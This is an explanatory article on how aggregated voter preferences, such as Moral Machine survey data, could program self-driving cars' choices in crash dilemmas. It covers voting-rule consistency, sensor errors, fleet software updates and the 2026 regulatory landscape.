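| Rule | One extreme voter | Slow change in group sizes | Does lying pay? | Unanimous preferences |
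|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average without a cap | Unlimited effect | Gradual, but steep if groups are nearly opposed | Yes | Respected |
| Clipped average | Moves it by at most 2C/N | Same as above | Yes, within the cap | Respected |
| Trimmed mean | Small effect | Slightly steeper than the average | Yes | Can fail |
| Coordinate-wise median | Small effect unless opinion is evenly split | Can jump | Sometimes, for choices | Can fail |
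| Geometric median | Small effect unless opinion is evenly split | Can jump | Sometimes, most under polarisation | Respected |
| Angular mean | Small effect unless groups are almost exactly opposed | In proportion | Yes | Respected |
| Random dictatorship | Decides with probability 1/N | In proportion, on average | No | Respected |

For a large survey of people who broadly agree, a clipped average seems the best choice. It limits the influence of extreme voters, preserves unanimous preferences, and doesn't jump the way the medians can. If the voters form two strongly opposed groups whose sizes are likely to change, the angular mean is steadier, provided the groups are not almost exactly opposite. Medians make most sense when a developer is more worried about a minority of fake or malicious participants than about a shift in the population. The geometric median is the safer of the two because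 it never overrides a unanimous preference. Only random dictatorship, which chooses one voter by lottery, completely removes the incentive to lie, but few people would accept that way of programming a car.

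## Does the vehicle choose consistently when its options change?

Taking the mean or median, or drawing one voter by lottery, gives the vehicle a single fixed vector. Any fixed vector makes its choices consistent when the options change, a property Noothigattu and colleagues call stability.

Let A be a set of options and f(A) its winner, or winners if several tie. Let B be a smaller set that contains only options from A. The choices are consistent if

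f(B) = f(A) ∩ B whenever f(A) ∩ B is not empty.

Under this condition, if any winner from A remains in B, the winners from B are exactly those remaining winners. If a blocked road removes every winner from A, the condition doesn't restrict which options win from B.

Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, write it in the same form and trace it to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it down into two conditions that the economist Amartya Sen studied:

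- **Contraction:** an option that wins from a larger set also wins from any smaller set that includes it.
- **Expansion:** if two options both win from a smaller set, then in a larger set either both win or neither does.

Expansion only matters when options tie. Exact ties between weighted sums are rare, so for a vehicle contraction does nearly all the work.

### How a losing option can change the winner

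Voting rules can easily violate contraction. In an example by Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The table shows each option's Borda points, counting each half as one voter:

| Available options | x | y | u | w | v | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | x |
| Only w, x and y | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – | y |

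Every voter ranks x above u and v, but removing u and v makes x lose to y. Under the Borda count, one option's lead over another in a ranking is the number of places it is ahead. With all five options, x is three places ahead of y in one ranking and two places behind in the other. Removing u and v cuts the three-place lead to one but leaves the two-place deficit, because w still separates y from x.

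Copeland's method fails on the same electorate. With all five options, x wins because it beats u and v head to head, while y beats only w and ties with x. Without u and v, x beats nothing and y still beats w, so y wins. A vehicle using either rule could therefore switch from x to y because a lorry blocked u and v, which the vehicle would not have chosen anyway.

### Why one vector is enough

Under a fixed vector, removing options does not change the scores of the others. So if the highest score in A is s and an option with that score remains in B, the winners from B are the remaining options that score s, as the definition requires.

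The converse also holds. As Brandt and Harrenstein recount, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that choices satisfy the weak axiom only if they follow a single complete and transitive ranking of all the options. A vehicle that chooses consistently from every possible set of options must therefore behave as if it had such a ranking. A vector is a compact way to store the ranking, but a legal code that ranked every outcome would work equally well.

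Real electorates often have no master list to discover. Suppose a vehicle must kill a passenger, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and three invented voters give these scores:

| | Passenger dies | Pedestrian dies | Cyclist dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Emil | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Farah | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −2.33 | −2.67 |

These voters prefer the passenger's death to the pedestrian's, the pedestrian's to the cyclist's, and the cyclist's to the passenger's, each by two votes to one. Whichever option is chosen when all three are available would therefore lose a head-to-head vote against one of the others. So any rule that decides between two options by majority vote must violate contraction here.

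Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can meet his other conditions and also follow a transitive ranking in every electorate. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) reports that theorists have identified contraction as the main cause of such impossibility results, while expansion conditions contribute much less.

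The average avoids this because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. A vehicle that follows it kills the passenger whenever that is possible and otherwise the pedestrian. Between the passenger and the cyclist, it kills the passenger even though Emil and Farah would both rather the cyclist died, because Dora's margin of 4 outweighs their combined margin of 2.

### Extending the result to voting rules

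Noothigattu and colleagues describe the vehicle's final step as an election, so the short argument about scores is not enough to prove consistency. The average vector's random model assigns a probability to each possible ranking, and a voting rule picks the winner from these rankings. The researchers prove that the Borda count and Copeland's method choose consistently in this setting, although both fail to do so for the two-ranking electorate above.

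Their proof relies on an idea they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as its twin, the ranking in which only a and b have changed places. The proof then has three steps:

1. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the higher score swap-dominates the other. Take two utility values u₁ > u₂. Dividing the probability density of a getting u₁ and b getting u₂ by the density of the reverse gives exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(β̄·a − β̄·b)), which is at least 1 if a has the higher score. Adding up over all utility values that produce a given ranking shows that the ranking is at least as common as its twin.
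2. Removing other options doesn't change which of two options dominates. It only merges rankings that differ in where the missing options stood, and every merged ranking still has its merged twin.
3. The Borda count follows this order. If a is k places above b in some ranking, that ranking and its twin together add k times the difference between their probabilities to a's lead. No pair of twins can reduce the lead, so a higher-scoring option always gets more points. Copeland's method follows the order too, since a beats b and also beats everything that b beats.

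Both rules therefore pick exactly the highest-scoring options from every set. The two-ranking electorate is different because neither x nor y swap-dominates the other. The two halves disagree about which option is better, and swapping x and y in either half's ranking gives a ranking that nobody holds.

Swap-dominance alone does not protect every rule. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Noothigattu and colleagues consider these shares of voters:

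| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35% |
| b, a, c | 35% |
| c, a, b | 10% |
| a, c, b | 10% |
| b, c, a | 10% |

Option a swap-dominates b, but 45% of voters rank each one first, so they tie under plurality. If c is removed, its supporters switch to a, which then wins alone by 55% to 45%. Plurality therefore violates contraction, because b no longer wins even though it is still available.

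This example matters less for the vehicle because a and b could not tie under the Thurstone–Mosteller model if a had a strictly higher score. Every ranking that places a above b would then be strictly more common than the same ranking with the two swapped, including the rankings with a in first place. Plurality would therefore also pick the highest-scoring option.

#### More rules and more kinds of error

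Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, replace swap-dominance with two weaker comparisons. Under pairwise majority dominance, option a dominates option b if at least as many rankings put a above b as put b above a. Under position dominance, a dominates b if, for every k, a appears in the top k places at least as often as b does.

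These comparisons extend the consistency result to any scoring rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, and to several majority-based rules, including those of Kemeny, Nanson and Black. The result requires a model that orders all options the same way in every set. In an ordinary electorate, the Kemeny, Nanson and Black rules can each elect b but not a, even though a majority ranks a above b.

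Fioravanti and colleagues also show that the result holds when the random errors follow a Poisson, gamma or one of several other distributions instead of a normal one, so it is not specific to the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

They suggest that a designer can cite the known virtues of all these rules to justify a vehicle's decision. This justification is weak because the rules agree as a result of a single vector generating all the rankings, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the vector is right.

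They also present stability as a safeguard when information is missing or noisy, but the theorem only covers removing options, and a sensor error changes an option's features. With the average of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's vectors, staying on course scores −1.2 and swerving −1.6. If a faulty seat sensor counts five passengers instead of three, the score for staying falls to −2.0 and the vehicle swerves, even though the averaged vector still satisfies stability.

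### How faithful is the average to the voters?

All these theorems concern rankings derived from one average vector. The voters' own rankings may contain cycles, like those of Dora, Emil and Farah, so a rule that used them directly could be inconsistent. Replacing the voters with their average makes the choices consistent, but the vehicle sometimes chooses an option that would not win under the voters' combined rankings.

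Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the average's choices with the Borda winners from the voters' modelled rankings. In simulations, they drew each voter's true weights from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on values between −1 and 1. They ran 50 tests of 100 dilemmas each. Agreement rose with the number of voters, and the simulated figures below are the highest it reached. The Moral Machine figures come from the test with fitted vectors.

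| Voters | Features | Options | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 3 | 96.2% |
| Simulated | 10 | 5 | 93.9% |
| Simulated | 20 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Moral Machine | 23 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Moral Machine | 23 | 10 | 95.1% |

Agreement falls as the number of options grows, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a close rival to the winner.

The comparison favors the average more than a headcount would, because each voter's ranking includes random error. Ana, Ben and Carla have margins for staying on course of −0.4, −0.3 and 1.9, so in the model they vote to stay 34%, 38% and 97% of the time. Staying therefore gets 57% of the votes. The average also favors staying, so the test would record a match, even though two of the three voters prefer swerving.

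If all three vectors were five times longer, Ana and Ben would rarely vote against their preference. The average would still choose to stay, but staying would get only 36% of the votes, so the test would record a mismatch. The 98.2% figure depends on the lengths of the fitted vectors, which are partly arbitrary for people with few answers.

#### Faithful does not mean steady

These figures measure how faithful the average is to one electorate, so they don't show what happens when the electorate changes. In the earlier town of 1,000 voters, ten people switching sides turns a 505–495 split into 495–505 and reverses nearly 8% of the disputed choices. The old and new electorates are mirror images, so with options distributed symmetrically, the average is as faithful to the new one as it was to the old, and an accuracy test would give the same result before and after the switch.

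Representing voters more accurately can even reduce consistency. A mixture of several models might represent them more accurately than one average, but Noothigattu and colleagues note that their theory would not apply to it. The electorate whose voters rank the options either x, u, v, y, w or y, w, x, u, v is in effect a mixture of two clusters, and the Borda count is inconsistent on it.

#### Rankings that a weighted sum cannot produce

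To choose consistently when its options change, a vehicle needs a single ranking of all possible options, but a weighted sum of features can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three options with values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. Their scores must rise or fall steadily with that value, so only two of the six possible rankings can occur.

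If a developer recorded age as one number, a vehicle that had to hit a person aged 10, 40 or 70 could never choose the 40-year-old, even if every voter wanted to spare both children and the elderly. The Moral Machine avoids this particular problem by counting children, adults and elderly people separately.

The same work proposes adding a small adjustment to each option's score, which makes any ranking possible. But the adjustments apply only to options that the developer has listed, so a vehicle in a new emergency would have to fall back on the weighted sum.

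A vector can also consistently contradict a choice that the voter has already made. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct a voter who compares three options, where *b* and *c* are nearly identical and *a* is far from both. When the fitting step caps the vector's length, it reduces the loss most by matching the voter's choices in the two comparisons that involve *a*. The resulting vector ranks *b* above *c*, although the voter chose *c* over *b*. They also show that polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, like linear models, can reverse a unanimous preference when fitted to pooled answers.

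Any scoring function, however complicated, is consistent across option sets, so a consistency test would not detect these errors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimous preferences in an idealised case where the differences between compared options have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions, which is a reason to design the survey's questions carefully.

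### Should the other options matter?

Not everyone accepts that people's choices should be unaffected by the options they don't take, though this has so far seemed obvious for a vehicle. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as goals, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate contraction, but not wanting to take the last piece of fruit is a sensible reason for them.

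People's moral choices also depend on what other options they have. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. *Trolley problems in context* found that letting people choose between redirecting the trolley, pushing a person into its path and doing nothing could make the option that saves the most lives less attractive. *When killing the heavy man seems right*, by contrast, found that adding options made people more likely to prefer pushing one person to doing nothing when the materials were adapted, but the original version of the scenario produced no significant effect.

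Moral Machine voters compared only two outcomes at a time, so their answers cannot show whether a third option would change their preference between the first two. If such changes result only from how the options are presented, the vehicle is better off without them. But some voters may hold a principle, such as that a car should never hit a bystander if it could hit a wall instead, and may judge a choice between two bystanders differently. A weighted sum of each option's casualties cannot represent that principle.

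A developer could add a feature that records whether the car could have hit a wall. Brandt and Harrenstein mention this kind of solution, in which an option's description includes the rejected alternatives. It formally preserves consistency, because hitting a bystander when the car could have hit a wall counts as a different option from hitting a bystander when it couldn't. But it also makes the guarantee nearly empty. If every description includes the whole set of alternatives, no option appears in two different sets, so any behaviour counts as consistent.

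### Two surveys, two consistent vehicles

Consistency across option sets also places no restriction on how one average vector relates to the next. Suppose the vehicle can stay on course and kill three passengers, swerve left and kill two pedestrians, or swerve right and kill one passenger and two pedestrians. Ana, Ben and Carla take part in the first survey, and Carla drops out before the second:

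| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights (passenger, pedestrian) | (−0.4, −0.8) | (−0.45, −0.5) |
| Score for staying | −1.2 | −1.35 |
| Score for swerving left | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Score for swerving right | −2.0 | −1.45 |
| Choice from all three | Staying | Swerving left |
| Choice if the right is blocked | Staying | Swerving left |

Blocking the right-hand side changes nothing within either column, as the theorem guarantees, but the old car stays on course while the updated car swerves left. Someone who saw an old car stay on course with three options and an updated car swerve left with two might well conclude that the blocked road caused the difference.

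## How can a fleet stay consistent while its voters change?

The public might reasonably expect a car to treat the same emergency the same way today and tomorrow, and two cars to treat it alike. A software update shouldn't reverse a choice without good reason, and neither should a small sensor error. Cars with the same vector and the same measurements always make the same choice, apart from exact ties, but cars whose vectors or measurements differ may choose differently.

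Cars do not all install an update at once, so their vectors differ for a while. When half the fleet has the new version, two randomly chosen cars will disagree half the time about any dilemma where the update reverses the decision. The developer could send the new vector out early and have every car switch to it at the same moment, although cars without a connection would still miss the change.

### Errors in what the car detects

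Let z be the true difference between two options' features, and suppose the sensors measure z + e. The margin becomes β̄·(z + e) = β̄·z + β̄·e, so the error shifts it by β̄·e. The choice reverses when this shift has the opposite sign to the true margin and is larger in magnitude. A small error can therefore reverse a near-tie even if the electorate never changes. For example, if a margin of 0.01 separates hitting a man from hitting a woman, it disappears when the software misclassifies the woman as a man.

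A sensor error can change the margin far more than replacing one voter. With 1,000 voters whose vectors have length at most 1, replacing one of them changes the weight for each man killed by at most 0.002. If that weight is −0.5, a sensor that overlooks one man changes the margin by 0.5, 250 times as much.

Uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is there can change the car's choice, just as a mistake can. In the three-voter example, the average weights are −0.4 per passenger and −0.8 per pedestrian, and the car stays on course, killing three passengers to spare two pedestrians. Suppose the software multiplies each pedestrian's weight by the probability that the person is really there. If it is 90% sure of each pedestrian, swerving scores 2 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.44, which is worse than the −1.2 for staying, so the car still stays on course. If fog lowers its confidence to 70%, swerving scores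 −1.12 and the car swerves. Two cars with identical vectors could therefore make opposite choices on the same road because one has a dirty camera.

### Updating the vector

The simplest policy is to freeze the vector when a car leaves the factory. Each car then stays consistent with itself for life, but cars from different model years may disagree. Freezing one vector for the whole fleet avoids this, but the cars then never follow a change in opinion. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, expect opinion to change. Human error causes most fatal crashes today, so self-driving cars could make driving much safer. Once few people drive, the public may judge the cars by the crashes that remain, and programming that was acceptable in 2023 may not be acceptable in 2033.

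Regular surveys would detect such changes, but the results would be noisy. In the earlier example where x truly leads y by 0.02, a survey of 1,000 voters puts the wrong option ahead 26% of the time. Two independent surveys therefore produce different winners nearly 40% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74), even if nobody has changed their mind. With 10,000 voters, this falls to about 4%.

Blending old and new vectors reduces the noise. If each new survey counts for a fifth of the blend and the previous blend for four-fifths, the typical random change between releases is 85% smaller than if each survey replaced the last. But after a lasting change in opinion, the blend takes four surveys to move more than halfway to the new average.

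Before releasing an update, the developer can also run the old and new vectors on a fixed set of test dilemmas and publish the share of choices that reverse. The developer should publish this share for each type of dilemma, because the overall figure can hide a large change in one type. If 2% of the test dilemmas set one man against one woman, an update could reverse all of these and the overall share could still be only 2%. The developer should also compare each version with the original, since ten updates that each reverse 1% of choices could together reverse up to 10%.

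A stricter policy keeps the old choice, x, unless the new vector favours y by more than a threshold h. With 1,000 voters, the random error in the margin is about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 would block nearly all accidental reversals. It would also block some real reversals. If the public came to favour y by 0.05, the fleet would still choose x.

This trade-off gets easier as surveys grow. A threshold of three times the random error is about 0.09 with 1,000 voters but only 0.003 with 1.3 million, so in a very large survey the threshold can screen out noise and still let small changes of opinion through.

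Thresholds also make choices depend on history. Two manufacturers might survey the same voters today but program opposite choices, because they started from different vectors and the new margin is within the threshold.

### When scores are too close to call

Another remedy is to treat options with similar scores as tied and use a default rule to choose between them. Suppose a car can stay on course, swerve slightly or swerve sharply, and the options score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. (Only the differences between scores affect the choice, so the scores need not be negative.) The software treats any option that scores less than 1 point from the best as tied with it, then picks the tied option that needs the least steering.

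| Available options | Tied with the highest score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Slight swerve, sharp swerve | Slight swerve |
| Staying and slight swerve | Staying, slight swerve | Staying |

Staying ties with the slight swerve, and the slight swerve ties with the sharp one, but the sharp swerve beats staying by 1.2, so being "too close to call" is not transitive. With all three options available, the sharp swerve rules out staying, and the default picks the slight swerve. If a parked lorry blocks the sharp swerve, nothing rules out staying, and the default picks staying. The car's choice changes because it lost an option it was not going to take. A fixed vector alone never causes this, so the tie band breaks consistency across option sets.

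The update threshold can also fail, because removing an option the car didn't choose can change its choice. Suppose the old vector ranked staying first, the slight swerve second and the sharp swerve third, and the new one gives the scores above. With a threshold of 1 and all three options available, the car picks the sharp swerve, which scores 1.2 more than staying, the old choice. If staying becomes impossible, the old choice is the slight swerve. The sharp swerve scores only 0.6 more than that, so the car swerves slightly.

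Rounding every score to the nearest whole number avoids the problem, because options tie only if their scores round to the same number. Staying rounds to 0 and both swerves round to 1, so staying loses whether or not the sharp swerve is available. But scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different, and a tiny sensor error can still reverse a choice. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for staying on course also preserves consistency, since every option keeps a single score. But like rounding, it still leaves fragile cases, because the bonus only moves them to other pairs of options.

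The default needs a justification. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe a study in which people chose which of two infants to save. Participants tended to prefer a coin toss when the infants' life expectancies were close, such as 40 and 41 years, but when the choice was between one life and five, 107 of 109 saved the five. A coin toss may therefore seem fair in a near-tie, but it would make two cars in the same situation act differently half the time. Staying on course is predictable, and Moral Machine visitors slightly preferred it, though Savulescu and colleagues point out that this preference may be status quo bias.

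### A scoring function designed for updates

Gros, Kester and colleagues built a scoring function in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), and they want society to revise it continually. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, and gave each 24 dilemmas. Six features described the options: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage. Gros and colleagues fitted models to the pooled answers of everyone who passed the attention checks and did not estimate a vector for each person.

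The models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gros and colleagues attribute the low agreement to legitimate differences in values. Wavering could also contribute, since some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

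The function first compares how severe the physical harm is. If one option causes at most a minor injury and the other causes a serious injury or death, the car takes the milder option. If both options are mild or both are severe, the function compares weighted sums, with different weights for mild and severe cases. For example, harming someone who isn't responsible for the danger has a weight of −0.72 in mild cases and −1.89 in severe ones.

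This rule is consistent across option sets because every option is either mild or severe and has one score within its group. But it is very sensitive to misclassification. Mistaking a minor injury for a serious one changes which weights apply or decides the choice outright, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could lead to ethically inconsistent outcomes. The rule that milder harm is always preferred also needs more evidence, because it came from a pilot study and the main experiment never compared a mild outcome with a severe one.

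Gros and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, then revise the weights or add features if people object. This could reveal mistakes that a survey would miss. But they propose no threshold for how much disagreement should trigger an update, and without one, a fleet's behavior could change in response to noise.

### Which changes should a fleet follow?

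Savulescu and colleagues point out that nearly everyone once held views that most people now regard as prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subordinate to men. A vector frozen at that time would have preserved the prejudice. Regular surveys would have kept the fleet in line with public opinion, so they would have removed the prejudice only after most people had changed their minds. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that moral progress may depend on reasoned challenges to common opinion.

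They also raise more direct objections to using raw preferences. Many people would probably favour their own ethnic group, and it would be unacceptable for a car to do the same, however many people supported it. People's answers also vary with their mood and the wording of the question, and majority rule can let a majority exploit minorities.

On the other hand, ignoring the public would leave the decision to ethicists, who disagree with each other. Their theories also rest partly on intuitions, which wording can affect too. A policy's agreement with public preferences is also a reason in its favour in a democracy. Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose to screen survey answers for bias and then check which preferences fit the main ethical theories:

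- Utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism all reject sex as a reason to spare someone. (Contractualism favours the rules people would choose without knowing who they will be.)
- Utilitarianism and contractualism support saving more lives, as does the public.
- Age and disability need more debate and evidence.

Screening could make a fleet steadier. If the weights for men and women must be equal, a choice between one man and one woman is an exact tie that the default settles, and new surveys can't change that. But the result then also depends on who does the screening, and a new committee might remove different features.

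The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole approach, comparing it to asking people whether they would prefer the world to be flat. Paulo and colleagues reply that public preferences can legitimately inform democratic lawmaking, and that research has not shown philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. They accept that policymakers must be able to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. Averaging voters' preferences does not provide this safeguard, so someone would have to add it.

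Paulo and colleagues take more seriously the criticism that Moral Machine visitors could not ask the car to treat both groups equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added this option in an experiment, 77.3% of participants chose it over sparing either children or the elderly. The option's wording may have suggested that nobody would die, and the figure was 61.1% in a later experiment with different wording. In that experiment, only 17.9% of participants wanted equal treatment when the car could save more lives.

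Awad and colleagues replied that 585,531 visitors could adjust their results with sliders, and that the strong preferences, including the one for sparing the young, remained. Paulo and colleagues note that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier choices. They also consider "equality" ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random.

This dispute matters for updates because a better questionnaire could shift the average sharply even if nobody changed their mind. A developer who wants to add an equality option should give the old and new questionnaires to similar groups at the same time. The difference between the groups would show how much of the shift comes from the questions.

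### One vector or one per region?

A single worldwide vector gives the same answer everywhere, but it may contradict local opinion. Savulescu and colleagues note that people in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young, unlike people worldwide. Gros and colleagues favour repeating their experiment in each country or region and using local weights.

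With regional vectors, a car's choices could change at a border, as speed limits do. The vector would have to depend on the car's location, because if it depended on where the owner registered the car, two cars on the same street could make different choices. Regional vectors also keep a shift in one country's opinion from affecting cars elsewhere, whereas a worldwide average would change for every car.

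National averages have more random error than a worldwide average because they use fewer voters. The smallest national sample in the cluster analysis by Awad and colleagues had 101 people. If each voter's estimated margin is typically off by 1, the error in that country's average is about 0.1, and the wrong option wins 42% of the time when the true margin is 0.02. Small countries could pool their voters with similar neighbours. The choice between worldwide and regional vectors affects only the dilemmas on which regions disagree.

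### The law in late 2026

Law and official guidance set some limits on a fleet's choices, whatever the voters want. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued guidelines that ban distinctions based on personal features. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the ban covers age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, and the guidelines put protecting people ahead of protecting property. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that the government adopted a plan in August 2017 to implement the rules. Germany's Road Traffic Act has included a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics since 2021. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless find the German law on moral dilemmas ambiguous.

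The ban would also make preferences easier to measure. Without distinctions between types of people, the Moral Machine's 23 features shrink to about four: the number of people, the number of animals, whether the victims are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. A survey of 14 suitable questions would provide 3.5 answers per weight instead of 0.6.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last amended in March 2026, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses. It defines an "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than manual driving would pose in comparable conditions. Two vectors that led to the same number of equally serious injuries, but to different victims, would do equally well on this measure. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also focuses on overall safety, requiring the government to write safety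 principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Rules on software already cover part of what a consistent fleet needs. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, governs software updates. Slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, list what manufacturers must record for each update, including its purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether it affects the vehicle's approval requirements. The EU regulation also defines an identification number for the driving software that matters for approval. If this software included the average vector, investigators could identify which version a car was using when it crashed. Keeping records does not limit how many choices an update may reverse.

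In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The draft rules took a "safety assurance" approach, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that automated cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must monitor them on the road, equip them to store safety data, and show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. That last requirement does not help a car choose between two people who would suffer equal harm.

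The rules exist in two forms under separate treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries must bring into their own law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency. The other is UN Regulation 185, which was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, after which it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members disagree. Under a request listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, both versions would go through at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. A developer may therefore have to change a fleet's choices even if its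 voters' answers stay the same.
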